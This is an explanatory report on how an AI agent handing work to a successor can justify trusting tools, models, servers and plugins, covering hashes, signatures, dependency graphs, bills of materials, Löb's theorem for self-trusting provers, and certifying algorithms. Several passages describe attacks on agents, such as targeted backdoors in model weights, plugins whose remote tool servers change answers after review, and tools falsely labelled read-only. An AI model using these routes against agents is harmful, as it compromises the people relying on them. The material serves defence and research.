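# How an AI can justify trusting the tools and resources it hands to a successor

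## What is handed over, and what has to be trusted

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task over many steps, such as writing and running code, looking things up and calling other software. An agent may start a subagent to do part of a job, and a newer model may take over from an older one in the middle of a project. In this report, the *delegator* is the AI that passes on the task and the *successor* is the AI that takes it over.

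Along with the task, the successor usually gets programs, a machine to run on, other models to consult, stored data and connections to outside services, and the delegator chooses many of these. Anything outside the successor that it relies on is a *resource*. Neither AI can fully inspect most resources. A model consists of billions of numbers that nobody can read as instructions, a rented machine is in someone else's building, and the code behind a web service stays on its owner's servers. The delegator is still responsible for the resources it chooses. If the successor publishes faulty software because a testing tool reported success whatever the input, the successor may have reasoned well, and the mistake was handing over that tool.

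In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) gave the name *robust delegation* to a related problem, in which an agent wants to create a more intelligent successor that will help with its goals and will not turn that intelligence against it. Most of the difficulty they describe concerns the successor's goals and reasoning, but a successor with exactly the right goals still needs a proof checker that works. One of their premises applies to tools as much as to successors. An agent that is part of the world is smaller than the world, so it cannot hold an accurate, detailed model of everything around it. They also count an agent that is just trying to make a powerful tool as a case of robust delegation.

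### An invented handover

The following case is invented, down to the last detail. A small company maintains an optimisation library, software that finds the cheapest timetable or delivery route under given constraints. Its customers want more than plausible answers, so the project also includes formal mathematical proofs that the main algorithms return what they should. An AI has worked on the project for three months. A successor will take over for the next six, with write access to the code repository and a credential for publishing new releases. It receives five resources:

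- The **proof checker** reads a proof written out in full logical detail and accepts or rejects it. The successor relies on it to decide whether a proof about an algorithm is complete.
- The **plugin** comes from a third-party catalogue and helps with building and releasing the library. It contains written instructions, a script that runs after every edit, and the address of a remote tool server that reports which versions of outside packages are current and safe.
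- The **rented GPU server** is a machine in a cloud company's data centre with graphics processors, the chips that run large models. It runs the third-party model, the heavy computations and the proof checker.
- The **third-party model** is a language model that another company trained and then published as a file of weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The successor uses it to draft proofs and code cheaply.
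- The **document store** holds about 40,000 papers, design notes, test logs and reports from other agents, and returns the ones that match a search. The third-party model computes the search index. People and agents add documents every day.

### Properties and failures

Trusting the plugin can mean relying on it to have any of several properties. A resource is correct if it does what its *specification*, the precise statement of its job, requires. It is unaltered if it is still what its supplier released or what the delegator examined. It may also need to be up to date, to keep what the successor sends it confidential, and to be available when the successor needs it.

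A resource often has some of these properties without the others. The plugin can match its author's release byte for byte and still contain the author's bug. A note in the document store can have been accurate when someone wrote it but describe a function that the project has since removed. The rented server can compute every result correctly while an employee of the cloud company copies unreleased code out of its memory. The plugin's tool server can shut down in the fourth month, which hurts the project even though nobody deceived anyone.

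The cause of a failure also matters, because a safeguard that catches one cause can be useless against another. Running a computation twice will probably expose a random fault, such as a flipped bit in the GPU's memory. It won't expose a bug that a careless supplier left in the program, since the program makes the same mistake both times, but tests have a fair chance of catching it. A general attacker, someone who publishes a malicious plugin for anyone to install, will try to hide the bad behaviour from tests, but such an attacker has many victims, and one of them may notice and warn the others.

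An attacker who targets this particular handover is the hard case. That attacker may know which tests the delegator runs, and may plant a *backdoor*, hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker chooses, such as files with the optimisation library's name. Other users would never see it, so a long record of satisfied users is almost no evidence against a targeted attack, though it is decent evidence against carelessness and some evidence against a general attacker.

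A claim of trust is complete only when it names a resource, a property and a kind of failure. The delegator can use decades-old tools to strongly support the claim "The model's weights are unaltered, even if someone is attacking this project." The claim "The model's weights contain no backdoor" is far harder to support, even though it concerns the same file.

### Hashes, signatures and the trusted base

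The tool for the easier claim is a *cryptographic hash*, a function that turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, produces 256 bits. The same file always gives the same string, changing one character gives an unrelated string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file that matches a given string. Blind search would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts. A dishonest supplier could instead search variants of a good file and a bad file for a pair with the same string. This is somewhat easier but still takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, which is infeasible.

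The delegator can therefore record a hash of 64 hexadecimal characters for a model file of several hundred gigabytes, and the successor can recompute it before loading the model. A match shows that the bytes are the same, but not that the file was any good to begin with. The recorded hash must also be protected, because someone who can change it could replace the file without being detected.

A *digital signature* protects the recorded hash. The signer holds a private key and publishes a matching public key. Signing software combines the private key with the file's hash, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this file. If the delegator signs its list of hashes, nobody else can change the list unnoticed, provided the successor has the right public key. A valid signature does not show that the signer's judgement was sound or that the signer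 kept the private key safe, and a thief may now hold it. Signatures also do not expire by themselves. The signature on last year's release of a package is still valid today, so an attacker can offer the successor an old version with a known security hole, and it will pass every signature check.

Hashes and signatures shift reliance from some parts of a system to others. The *trusted base* is the set of parts whose failure would break a guarantee even if everything else worked. Calling a part "trusted" means only that the guarantee relies on it, not that it deserves trust. The base also depends on the guarantee. If the guarantee is that the routing algorithm provably returns the cheapest route, the base includes the proof checker, the machine it runs on, and the formal statement of the theorem, since a correct proof of the wrong statement wouldn't establish the guarantee. The third-party model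 that drafted the proof is not in the base, because a sound checker will reject a bad draft. If the guarantee is that nobody outside the company sees unreleased code, the rented server is still in the base, and so is the plugin's tool server if the plugin sends code there. The proof checker can be left out if it has no network access.

Keeping the base small helps limit the chance that the guarantee breaks. If the base has n parts and part i fails with probability pᵢ, that chance is at most p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ, whether or not the failures are independent. If each part has a 0.5% chance of failing, this upper bound is 20% for forty parts and 2% for four.

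### How agents attach tools

Today's agents make it easy to enlarge the trusted base without noticing. Many use outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common message format for agents and tool servers. Its main software kits had close to half a billion downloads a month, according to the July post announcing the current version (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the protocol's specification, describes how a tool call works. The agent's host program, the client, requests a list of tools from the server. For each tool, the server returns a name, a description in ordinary language and an input schema. The language model reads these, chooses a tool and fills in the arguments. The client sends the call, the server runs the tool, and the result goes back to the model. The successor never sees the tool's code. The server may also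 publish an output schema, which a client can use to reject text where a number belongs, but this check doesn't catch a wrong number.

The protocol allows a server's list of tools to change over time, so in a long handover the successor may not find the tools that the delegator examined. The list must not differ between connections, but it may differ according to the caller's credentials, so that a server can show each caller only the tools that the caller has permission to use. This also lets a server show one customer something that no other customer sees without breaking the protocol, which would help a targeted attacker. The July version removed sessions, so any request can now reach any of a server's machines. Evidence about the machine that answered the first call may therefore not apply to the one that answers the second.

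Servers can attach hints to a tool, for instance that it only reads data or that repeating a call is harmless. Clients must treat these hints as untrusted unless they trust the server. Model Context Protocol (2026) explains that a server can label a tool read-only and delete the user's files anyway. The default is to assume that a tool without hints makes destructive changes and reaches outside systems. The post recommends that anyone who needs a guarantee get it from network controls or from a sandbox, which restricts what a program can touch.

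Agents also take on written instructions. Agent Skills' *Specification* defines a skill as a folder that contains instructions in ordinary prose, in a file named SKILL.md, and optionally scripts and reference documents. At startup, agents read only each skill's name and description, about 100 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word). They read the full instructions when they activate the skill, and the other files only when a step requires them.

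A plugin packages these parts together. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a plugin is a directory that can hold skills, subagent definitions, connections to tool servers, and hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set moments, such as after an edit. An enabled plugin is present in every session, and anything it runs has the user's privileges. A plugin can also require other plugins, according to Claude Code's *Plugins reference*.

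In August 2026, the software company Red Hat traced the resulting chain, in which a skill invokes a command, the command calls a script, and the script contacts a tool server. The user agreed to one installation, but not to any of these steps individually. What the remote server returns can change without any edit to the plugin, so no review of the plugin can catch the change. Red Hat also wrote that plugin updates come with no hash of the contents. Its claim that they come with no version pinning is too strong, since Claude Code's reference describes a version field that holds most plugins at a version until the author changes it. But that field is a label the author chose, so unlike a hash, it doesn't depend on the contents. Neither a version field nor a hash covers what the remote server returns.

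### Listing the dependencies

Before judging any resource, then, the delegator needs to know what comes with it. The method is to draw a graph. Each resource is a node, and an arrow runs from it to everything it needs in order to work. Each of those things gets arrows of its own, and the delegator keeps following them until it reaches something with no further dependencies or something it cannot see into. The second kind of stopping point should carry the mark "unknown", because a blank looks the same as an absence. For the invented handover, the first layer comes out like this (a package registry is a public site from which programs download ready-made code):

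| Resource | Relies directly on | Can change after the handover |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | its source code and compiler, a library of earlier proofs, the rented server | the server underneath it |
| Plugin | instructions, script, package registry, remote tool server | packages that the script downloads, everything the tool server returns |
| Rented GPU server | chips, firmware, operating system, the cloud company's staff and control software | firmware, operating system, staff |
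| Third-party model | weights, serving software, package registry, the rented server; further back, training data (unknown) | serving software and the server, though not the weights |
| Document store | hosting company, everyone who can add documents, the third-party model | documents and index, daily |

The last column marks whatever arrives or changes at run time. The delegator can inspect a fixed file once and record its hash, but it can't inspect a tool server's answers or future documents in advance, so the successor will have to judge them when they arrive. The standards for connecting to tools also change. Model Context Protocol (2026) announced in November that it will publish a new version of its specification every six months, so a new version will probably come out during the successor's project.

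The graph also shows which components are shared, which a plain list does not. The proof checker and the model both run on the rented server, and the search index is built there. The model proposes proofs and the checker accepts or rejects them, but the two are not independent, because someone who controls the server can supply both a false proof and a false acceptance. This is a *common-cause failure*, in which safeguards that look separate fail for one shared reason. Adding a second proof checker on the same server would not help. The third-party model is also a shared component, because it drafts the proofs and affects which documents the successor finds when it looks for objections to them. Both the plugin and the model's serving software depend on the package registry.

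### What bills of materials record

Suppliers already publish part of this graph in software bills of materials (SBOMs), which are machine-readable inventories of the components in a piece of software. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with other US agencies and partners from thirteen other countries, sets out what an SBOM should contain. It should list each component's name, version, producer, identifier, licence, hash and dependency relationships, including indirect dependencies at any depth. It should also record its own author, signature and date, and whether the author generated it before, during or after the build. The author should state whether any missing information is unknown or withheld. CISA names two widely used formats, SPDX and CycloneDX.

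Both the formats and the guidance are expanding to cover AI. Version 3.0.1 of the SPDX specification (SPDX, 2024) covers AI models and datasets as well as software builds, suppliers, provenance and known vulnerabilities. In May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a voluntary list of minimum elements for AI systems. For a model, the list includes the hash of the weights, the earlier models it derives from and how its producer trained it. For a dataset, it includes the hash, the origin and how the data was collected and labelled. The list also includes a description of how data flows to outside services.

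These records save the delegator a good deal of work but leave large gaps. The most awkward gap for agents is that CISA's rules let an SBOM exclude files that are not code. A skill file is prose, yet it steers the successor as directly as a script does, so a record can satisfy the rules and still omit the most influential file in the plugin. The G7 group considered a field for an AI system's level of autonomy and agreed that it would help in judging the damage from a compromise, but left it out. An inventory made when a supplier builds its software also cannot list the answers a tool server will later give or the people who will write to a document store.

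A component list may also be incomplete. CISA wants recipients to be able to conclude that a newly discovered flaw does not affect them if the flawed component is not on the list. That conclusion is reliable only if the list is complete, a problem TechInformed raised in *SBOM guidance adds detail but no test for missing components*. SPDX's *Implementing an AI BOM* (2024) acknowledges that many AI bills of materials are incomplete or inaccurate. A signature on such a record establishes only who made it. The delegator should treat the list as a supplier's statement, useful for drawing the graph, and compare it with what the software loads and contacts when it runs.

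### Four questions for every item

With the graph drawn, the delegator can put the same four questions to each node.

What goes on inside a resource matters much less if the successor can check its results. Proof drafts are the best case, provided there is good reason to include the checker in the trusted base. Searches are a bad case because the successor cannot see documents that the store failed to return.

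Showing the origin of the plugin and the model's weights requires evidence of who made them, what they were made from, and how, together with a hash that ties the evidence to the actual file.

*Can anyone show its present state?* Knowing that a tool or resource came from a good source doesn't help if it has changed since. This matters most for the rented server, because the successor needs to know what software is running now on a machine that only the cloud company can physically access.

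*Can the delegator limit the damage a tool or resource could do?* Even if the delegator cannot vouch for the plugin's script, the script cannot publish a release without access to the release credential.

For a given guarantee, a strong yes to one of the four questions can make the others nearly irrelevant, but most resources will get only a qualified yes to one or two. If all four answers are no, the delegator can leave the resource out or record its reliance on the resource as an assumption the successor can read.

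## Why a reasoner cannot vouch in general for a prover, even one like itself

The successor can use the third-party model's proof drafts only if there is good reason to trust the proof checker. The ideal reason would be a proof that everything the checker accepts is true. But a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 implies that a reasoner using the same logic as the checker cannot prove this, even if the reasoner knows exactly how the checker works.

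### An assistant that reports a proof

*Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) illustrates the difficulty with a machine M that reasons in a formal system S, a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference. M may take a certain action only after it has proved a sentence A. In the invented handover, A could be "the routing algorithm always returns the cheapest route", and the action could be publishing a release. To save time, M builds an assistant that searches for proofs in S. The assistant later reports that it has proved A.

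M built the assistant and knows how it works, so M can conclude that S contains a proof of A. But M's rule requires A itself, and S does not in general allow the step from "A is provable" to A. M therefore has to fetch the proof and check every line, even though it already knows the check will succeed. This is the problem of *naturalistic trust*, trust in another reasoner that is part of the agent's environment.

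M has the same trouble with its own proofs, which is the problem of *reflective trust*. M may be able to show by a short argument that S contains a proof of A, even when that proof is too long for any computer to write out. M then knows that a proof exists but still cannot act.

### Löb's theorem, step by step

A system that includes basic arithmetic can make statements about its own proofs, because numbers can serve as codes for formulas and proofs. Write Prov(A) for the arithmetical sentence which states that S proves A. *Soundness* is the property that whatever S proves is true, and the *soundness schema* expresses it as an infinite list of sentences, one for each A:

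Prov(A) → A

With the sentence Prov(A) → A from this list, M could infer A directly from the assistant's report. By Löb's theorem, however, S can prove this sentence, and so vouch for its own proofs of A, only if S can already prove A. In that case, M doesn't need the sentence to reach A.

The proof needs a peculiar sentence and three facts about provability. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, lists them as the conditions under which the theorem holds in any logic:

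- *Self-reference*: for any A there is a sentence L that S proves equivalent to Prov(L) → A. In words, L is "if S proves this sentence, then A".
- *Necessitation*: if S proves a sentence B, then S also proves Prov(B), because S can reproduce the mechanical check of a finished proof.
- *Distribution*: S proves Prov(B → C) → (Prov(B) → Prov(C)), because two proofs can be joined into one.
- *Introspection*: S proves Prov(B) → Prov(Prov(B)). This is necessitation again, but as a theorem of S.

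Now assume that S proves Prov(A) → A. Then S proves each of these lines:

1. L → (Prov(L) → A), which is half of the equivalence that defines L.
2. Prov(L → (Prov(L) → A)), by necessitation.
3. Prov(L) → Prov(Prov(L) → A), by distribution.
4. Prov(L) → (Prov(Prov(L)) → Prov(A)), by distribution again.
5. Prov(L) → Prov(Prov(L)), by introspection.
6. Prov(L) → Prov(A), from lines 4 and 5.
7. Prov(L) → A, from line 6 and the assumption.
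8. L, because L is equivalent to line 7.
9. Prov(L), by necessitation.
10. A, from lines 7 and 9.

The proof first uses the assumption at line 7, and the earlier lines hold for any sentence A, true or false. A system that proved the whole soundness schema would therefore prove every sentence, including 0 = 1. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case where A is 0 = 1. Prov(A) → A then amounts to the claim that S is consistent, which a consistent S cannot prove.

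Ahrenbach argues that the problem also arises outside arithmetic. In the standard logic of knowledge, it is an axiom that whatever an agent knows is true. If "the agent knows" replaces Prov, and the language has self-referential sentences, that axiom and Löb's theorem together imply that the agent knows everything. The standard logic of belief becomes inconsistent in a similar way. Ahrenbach gives up some of the usual axioms to avoid these results. Excluding self-referential sentences from the language would also avoid them, but Ahrenbach rejects this as a model of human-like reasoners because people understand such sentences.

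### From assistants to successors

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) covers the harder case of a successor that acts by itself. Suppose the delegator takes an action only if it can prove in S that the action serves the goal, and builds a successor with the same rule. The delegator can then prove "for every action a, if the successor takes a, then S proves that a serves the goal". To approve the successor, it must prove "for every action a, if the successor takes a, then a serves the goal". The soundness schema would let it infer the second statement from the first, but S cannot prove that schema.

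Here the delegator cannot read the successor's proofs, because the successor has not found them yet. It also cannot predict everything the successor will do, since a successor that predictable would add little. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff required that trust come instead from abstract reasoning about how the successor works, and called this requirement the *Vingean principle*. They called agents that approve successors built on their own pattern *tiling agents*, because the pattern repeats like tiles across a floor.

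A stronger system can vouch for a weaker one. Let S+1 be S with the soundness schema for S added as axioms, S+2 the same extension of S+1, and so on. A delegator that reasons in S+3 can approve a successor in S+2, which can approve one in S+1, which can approve one in S, where the chain ends. A chain that starts at an infinite level also ends, because logicians label these levels with ordinals, numbers that continue past all the whole numbers, and every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

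Each step down also loses mathematics that the successor might need. A standard example is the hydra game, in which a player chops heads off a branching monster that grows new ones after every chop. The player always wins eventually, whatever strategy they use. Peano arithmetic (PA), the usual axioms for the whole numbers, proves this for hydras of any one height but not for all heights at once. PA plus its own soundness schema proves it for all heights.

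Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted a formalism with four properties:

- Naturalistic trust: an agent can use the results of provers in its environment.
- Reflective trust: an agent can approve successors that reason as it does, including its own later self.
- Constant strength: no successor's mathematics falls below a fixed level.
- Reflective coherence: an agent that has proved "for every n, S proves A(n)" can conclude "for every n, A(n)".

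They achieved reflective trust and constant strength, by constructions with odd side effects. They did not achieve naturalistic trust, so even their successful agents could not accept A just because an assistant asserted it. Weaver shows that no consistent system that includes PA can have reflective coherence. Let S be a consistent system that includes PA, and let A(g) be "the number g does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in S". If g codes no such proof, S can confirm that by a mechanical check. If g does code one, S is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(g). This argument can be carried out within S, so S proves "for every g, S proves A(g)". If S could then infer "for every g, A(g)", it would have proved its own consistency.

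### Ways round, and what they cost

M can read the assistant's proof. By the last line, M has derived A for itself without relying on any claim about soundness. The assistant is still useful, because checking a proof usually takes far less work than finding one. But M cannot do this when the proof is too long to read, and a delegator cannot read proofs that its successor will find five months later.

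M's designers could instead relax the rule for acting, so that whenever A permits an action, Prov(A) permits it too. M can then act on the assistant's report, or on a short proof that a very long one exists. M already relies on S whenever it acts, but the new rule makes it rely on S slightly more, because a system can be free of contradictions and still prove, falsely, that A has a proof.

The relaxed rule also has gaps. M might prove "A, or S proves A" without proving either half. The action ought to be fine whichever half is true, but the rule does not permit it. Weaver calls this *disjunctive trust* and credits the formulation to Cameron Freer. Letting M also act on proofs of Prov(Prov(A)), and so on, does not help. M also cannot delete every "S proves" from a sentence and act on what remains. For example, PA proves "if PA proves its own consistency, then PA is inconsistent". Deleting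 "PA proves" from the quoted sentence leaves "if PA is consistent, then PA is inconsistent", which is false.

A more ambitious rule ends up permitting every action. Under this rule, M may take an action if it is *acceptable*, which means "safe, or provably acceptable". The definition is meant to allow any depth of proof about proofs while still ending in safety. But from the definition alone, S proves that if an action is provably acceptable, it is acceptable. By Löb's theorem, S then proves that the action is acceptable, whatever it is.

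#### Infinitely descending theories

One of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's constructions replaces the single system with an endless series of theories T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on. Each theory includes a common base theory and axioms stating that whatever the next theory proves is true. None has such axioms about itself.

In its plain form, the series fails. Adding 1 to every index in a T₀ proof turns it into a T₁ proof, and T₀ can prove that this always works. T₀ can therefore prove that T₁ has the same theorems of ordinary arithmetic as T₀. T₀ also has an axiom that whatever T₁ proves is true, so it can prove that its own arithmetic theorems are true. By Löb's theorem, T₀ is then inconsistent.

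The repair is to have each Tₙ vouch for Tₙ₊₁ only if the number n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZF, a standard system of set theory that is much stronger than PA. A mechanical check confirms this condition for any particular n, so every agent can approve the next. The index-shifting argument needs a proof that the condition holds for all n, which no theory in the series can provide. But T₀ can prove that a contradiction would follow if the condition held for every n, and therefore that some n violates it. An agent that reasons in T₀ thus holds the strange belief that ZF, on which most of modern mathematics could be built, is inconsistent.

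#### Parametric polymorphism

Their other construction uses one theory for every agent. It adds a symbol κ for a whole number that the axioms don't specify, and an axiom that if κ is above 0 and the theory proves A, then A holds with κ − 1 in place of κ. When a successor proves an action safe for κ steps, the agent that built it can conclude that the action is safe for κ − 1 steps, provided κ is above 0. That is enough for approval, and the next agent can repeat the argument. The theory is consistent because κ can stand for any whole number, however large.

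The agents never learn what κ is, so none of them sees the allowance run out. But the goal must now take the form "nothing goes wrong for κ steps", and it is hard to say what that belief means. Weaver finds both constructions clever and thinks their "nonstandard flavor" is probably unavoidable unless someone changes the problem.

#### Assertibility

Weaver proposes no longer requiring M to conclude that A is true. The proposal adds a new predicate, □A, which means that A is *assertible*, i.e. that there is a perfect rational justification for asserting A, whether or not that justification can be formalized in S. One may infer □A from A, but the system deliberately has no general principle for inferring A from □A. The enlarged system proves that everything it proves is assertible. Löb's theorem does not forbid this, since the conclusion is □A and not A.

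Weaver then adds a rule for acting, the box rule, under which □A permits any action that A permits. The assistant's report gives Prov(A), from which □A follows, and □A permits the action. The disjunctive case also works, because each half of "A, or S proves A" implies □A. The case with infinitely many A(n) works too, because the axioms make "for every n, A(n)" assertible if every A(n) is.

This approach has several drawbacks. Sentences that contain □ need intuitionistic logic, in which "B or not B" is not automatically true. M can't derive A from □A and can only act as if it had A. The designers choose the box rule from outside, as they do the simpler rule about Prov(A). S must also be sound, which is a stronger requirement than consistency. Weaver's example is PA with the false axiom "PA is inconsistent". This system is consistent, but it proves □(0 = 1) once assertibility is added. □A then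 follows for every A, so the box rule would permit every action that any sentence could permit.

The proposal works much better for assistants than for successors. A builder can accept finished results one at a time from a second agent that may only think and report, but has to approve all the agent's future judgements at once if it may also act. For that, Weaver resorts to a descending series of unspecified numbers much like κ. Restricting a subagent to proving things therefore simplifies the problem, and the delegator can often impose that restriction.

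### Reasoners who use probabilities

Löb's theorem is about reasoners who demand certainty. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that it does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning, and later work looked for forms of self-trust that remain possible in that setting.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen, Critch and colleagues, 2016) presents an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them every day as it computes more. The probabilities work like prices in a betting market. An algorithm of this kind is called a *logical inductor* if no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits against its prices while risking only a limited amount.

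A logical inductor comes to trust PA through experience, much as people do. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the probability that the inductor assigns on day n to "PA has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) symbols or fewer" approaches 1 as n increases. The same holds for stronger consistent systems such as ZFC. For inconsistent systems that are easy to name, it learns to expect a contradiction, even when the shortest one is very long. Its probability for the unrestricted sentence "PA is consistent" never approaches 1. However, the successor needs only the restricted claim, because every proof that its checker reads in six months will have a finite length.

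The theorem about self-trust reads roughly as follows, where P is a probability:

P now(A, given that P later(A) > p) ≳ p

Even if a logical inductor currently gives A a low probability, its probability for A conditional on later giving A more than 95% is at least about 95%. Taken literally, this rule would fail for some sentences. If A is "my later probability for this sentence will be below 0.5", then A is certainly false whenever the later probability is 0.5 or more. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this problem by replacing the sharp threshold with a function that rises gradually from 0 to 1. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the theory, describes this as limited-precision access to the later beliefs. The inductor gives A a very low probability conditional on a later probability of exactly 0.5, but roughly 0.5 conditional on one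 extremely close to 0.5.

This result has two serious limits for a delegator. The symbol ≳ means that the guarantee holds only eventually, and the theorem gives no date by which the inductor's trust in any particular claim becomes reasonable. The theorem also covers only the later beliefs of the same algorithm, so it doesn't support deferring to a third-party model.

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, sketch a different possibility, a *heuristic estimator*. This is a program that takes a set of arguments, which need not be proofs, and returns a best guess. Such a program could count the mere existence of a persuasive argument for a claim as a reason to believe the claim, which M could not do with the assistant's report. Löb's theorem does not seem to apply, because the estimator would treat the argument's existence as evidence without giving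 high probability to any sentence of the form "if there is such an argument, the claim is true". But they call the discussion speculative and know of no estimator with the basic properties they want.

#### Tiling with expected utility

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defines one agent as trusting another if, given the opportunity, it would not prefer to modify the other. This definition does not mention proof. The paper studies agents that follow *updateless decision theory* (UDT), which recommends the action the agent would have wanted to commit to before it saw its current situation.

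One version, UDT 1.1, chooses a complete policy in a single step, with a response to every possible observation. If outcomes depend only on how an agent behaves, not on how it thinks, such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, because for every policy that involves self-modification, another behaves identically without it and scores equally well. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because there is only one decision, so no agent has to trust a later agent.

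UDT 1.0 chooses one action at a time and is closer to a real handover. The paper proves that it too never strictly prefers a self-modifying action, under five assumptions. A self-modification may change the response to only one observation and may not force further self-modifications. Self-modifying must have the same value as behaving the same way without it. The agent must know that its later choice will follow the UDT rule, and must expect that choice to fit well with the current one. Finally, it must value the best later action at least as highly as it would if it knew which action that was. The paper compares this last assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and acknowledges that it almost violates the Vingean principle.

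They present these results as sketches, and the results cover less than a delegator would want. An agent can be content to leave another agent unmodified because it has false beliefs about that agent. The theory also leaves out hardware and assumes that the machine runs the software faithfully, but this is in doubt for the rented GPU server in the invented handover.

### Does the obstacle matter if agents do not act on proofs?

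Current language-model agents don't wait for a formal proof before they act, so it is unclear how much Löb's theorem matters for real handovers. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the post that announced the 2013 paper, Yudkowsky conceded that the model was very far from how a realistic AI would work. The argument for studying it anyway was that independent risks accumulate over a series of self-modifications. If each one has a 1% chance of causing disaster, the probability of getting through a hundred safely is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. But if a set of axioms is true, everything proved from it is also true, so the hundredth proof adds no new risk.

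One commenter replied that there could be ten billion equally plausible models of a future AI, and asked why this one deserved the work more than, say, a model based on the Chinese economy. The commenter thought it would be better to wait until it was clear what advanced AI would look like. Yudkowsky compared the problem to chess, arguing that anyone who cannot say how to play perfectly with unlimited computing power is confused about the game and will not be able to build a good player with limited power.

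The commenter was right to doubt the model, since the AI systems developed since then are neither theorem provers nor built from one. Yudkowsky's point about accumulating risk still holds, but proof is not the only way to address it. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the formal proof for each self-modification with a statistical certificate of improvement, and limits the total risk across the whole series. To keep the total chance of a wrong acceptance under 5%, for instance, one could allow 2.5% for the first change, 1.25% for the next, and keep halving. Later changes then need increasingly strong evidence, so the system will reject some real improvements. The certificate also covers only the objective that someone chose to measure.

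Löb's theorem rules out only a general proof of soundness from within the same system. A stronger system may be able to supply one, and the same system can still prove many specific facts about a successor, such as that it never sends a certain command. Recent papers sometimes overstate the theorem. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, interprets it as forbidding full certification of a successor, and proposes only approximate trust over a bounded period. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) establishes a related limit, that no program can correctly judge whether every proposed modification of an agent is an improvement. This does not rule out a proof about one particular modification.

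An AI that publishes a release because the checker accepted a proof is already following the relaxed rule, under which Prov(A) permits whatever A permits. Löb's theorem does not prevent the AI from following this rule, but the AI cannot justify the rule by a proof in the checker's own logic. The justification has to come from outside that logic.

### What a tool can and cannot prove about itself

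If the proof checker came with a proof, written in its own logic, that everything it accepts is true, the delegator should reject the checker. A logic that proves its own soundness schema proves every sentence, including false ones, so its proofs are not evidence that anything is true. A soundness proof in a stronger logic is real evidence, but the delegator then has to rely on the stronger logic, which cannot establish its own soundness either.

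A reasoner can prove the weaker claim that the checker accepts a proof only if every line follows from the axioms and rules of S. This claim is about what a program does, and Löb's theorem doesn't prevent a proof of it, even in S. Such a proof would rule out bugs that make the checker accept invalid proofs, but the soundness of S would remain an assumption.

The successor can check a finished proof without any guarantee about what the first checker will accept later. For example, if it receives the proof that the routing algorithm returns the cheapest route, it can go through the lines itself or run them through a different checker. So the delegator should hand over the proofs along with the checker's verdicts, and list the soundness of S among the assumptions of the handover.

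## Check the result instead of the tool

Running a finished proof through a checker is one case of a more general method. When an answer is much easier to check than to find, the successor can take it from a program it has no reason to trust, because a wrong answer fails the check whether it came from a bug, a faulty chip or an attacker. The program can still waste time by returning nothing useful, but the successor relies on the checker for correctness, and the checker is usually much smaller than the program.

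### Answers that come with a certificate

You can show that 8,633 is not prime by naming its factor 89, which one division confirms. The factor is a *certificate*, extra output that makes a result easy to check. In *Certifying Algorithms*, McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010) call a program a *certifying algorithm* if it returns a certificate with every answer. Given an input x, it returns an answer y and a certificate w. A separate checker reads all three and accepts only if w shows that y is a correct answer for x.

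Suppose a customer of the optimisation library has two vans and a list of pairs of deliveries that cannot share a van, and wants to know whether the deliveries can be split between the vans. An ordinary program returns only yes or no, and a wrong "no" looks the same as a right one. A certifying program that answers yes also returns the split, and the checker goes through the list to confirm that no conflicting pair shares a van. If the answer is no, the program returns a ring of an odd number of deliveries, in which each conflicts with the next and the last conflicts with the first. In a ring of five, A to E, putting A in van 1 forces B into van 2, C into van 1, D into van 2 and E into van 1, where it conflicts with A. The checker only has to confirm that the ring has an odd number of deliveries and that each conflict is in the customer's list.

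Finding these certificates takes little extra work. The program puts one delivery in van 1, everything that conflicts with it in van 2, everything that conflicts with those in van 1, and so on, noting which earlier delivery decided each choice. If two conflicting deliveries end up in the same van, it follows its notes back from both until the trails meet. The two trails, joined by that conflict, form an odd ring. The program's author has to know that every impossible case contains such a ring, but the successor only needs to see why the ring it is given rules out a split.

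For an optimisation library, the most useful certificates are lower bounds on cost. Suppose a customer needs at least 10 trips, at least 4 of them by large truck, and a trip costs 3 by large truck and 2 by small truck. A solver proposes 4 large and 6 small trips, for a cost of 24, and returns the multipliers 2 and 1 as a certificate. The checker adds twice the condition "large + small ≥ 10" to once the condition "large ≥ 4" and gets "3 × large + 2 × small ≥ 24". The left side is the cost, so no plan can cost less than 24. Every linear problem that has a best solution also has multipliers that give a bound equal to the best cost. If the answer must be in whole numbers, the best such bound may be lower than the true minimum, and the certificate then shows only how far from optimal the plan could be.

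Widely used software has made errors that even a crude check would have caught. McConnell and colleagues report that version 4.2 of Mathematica, asked to minimise x subject to x = 1 and x = 2, returned 2. The algorithm library LEDA had a function to test whether a network can be drawn without crossing lines, and it wrongly rejected some networks. Neumann, Schmidt and Rizkallah report in *How to Trust the Output of Your Program* that users found the error only after years of intensive use. LEDA's developers fixed the function and made it return certificates.

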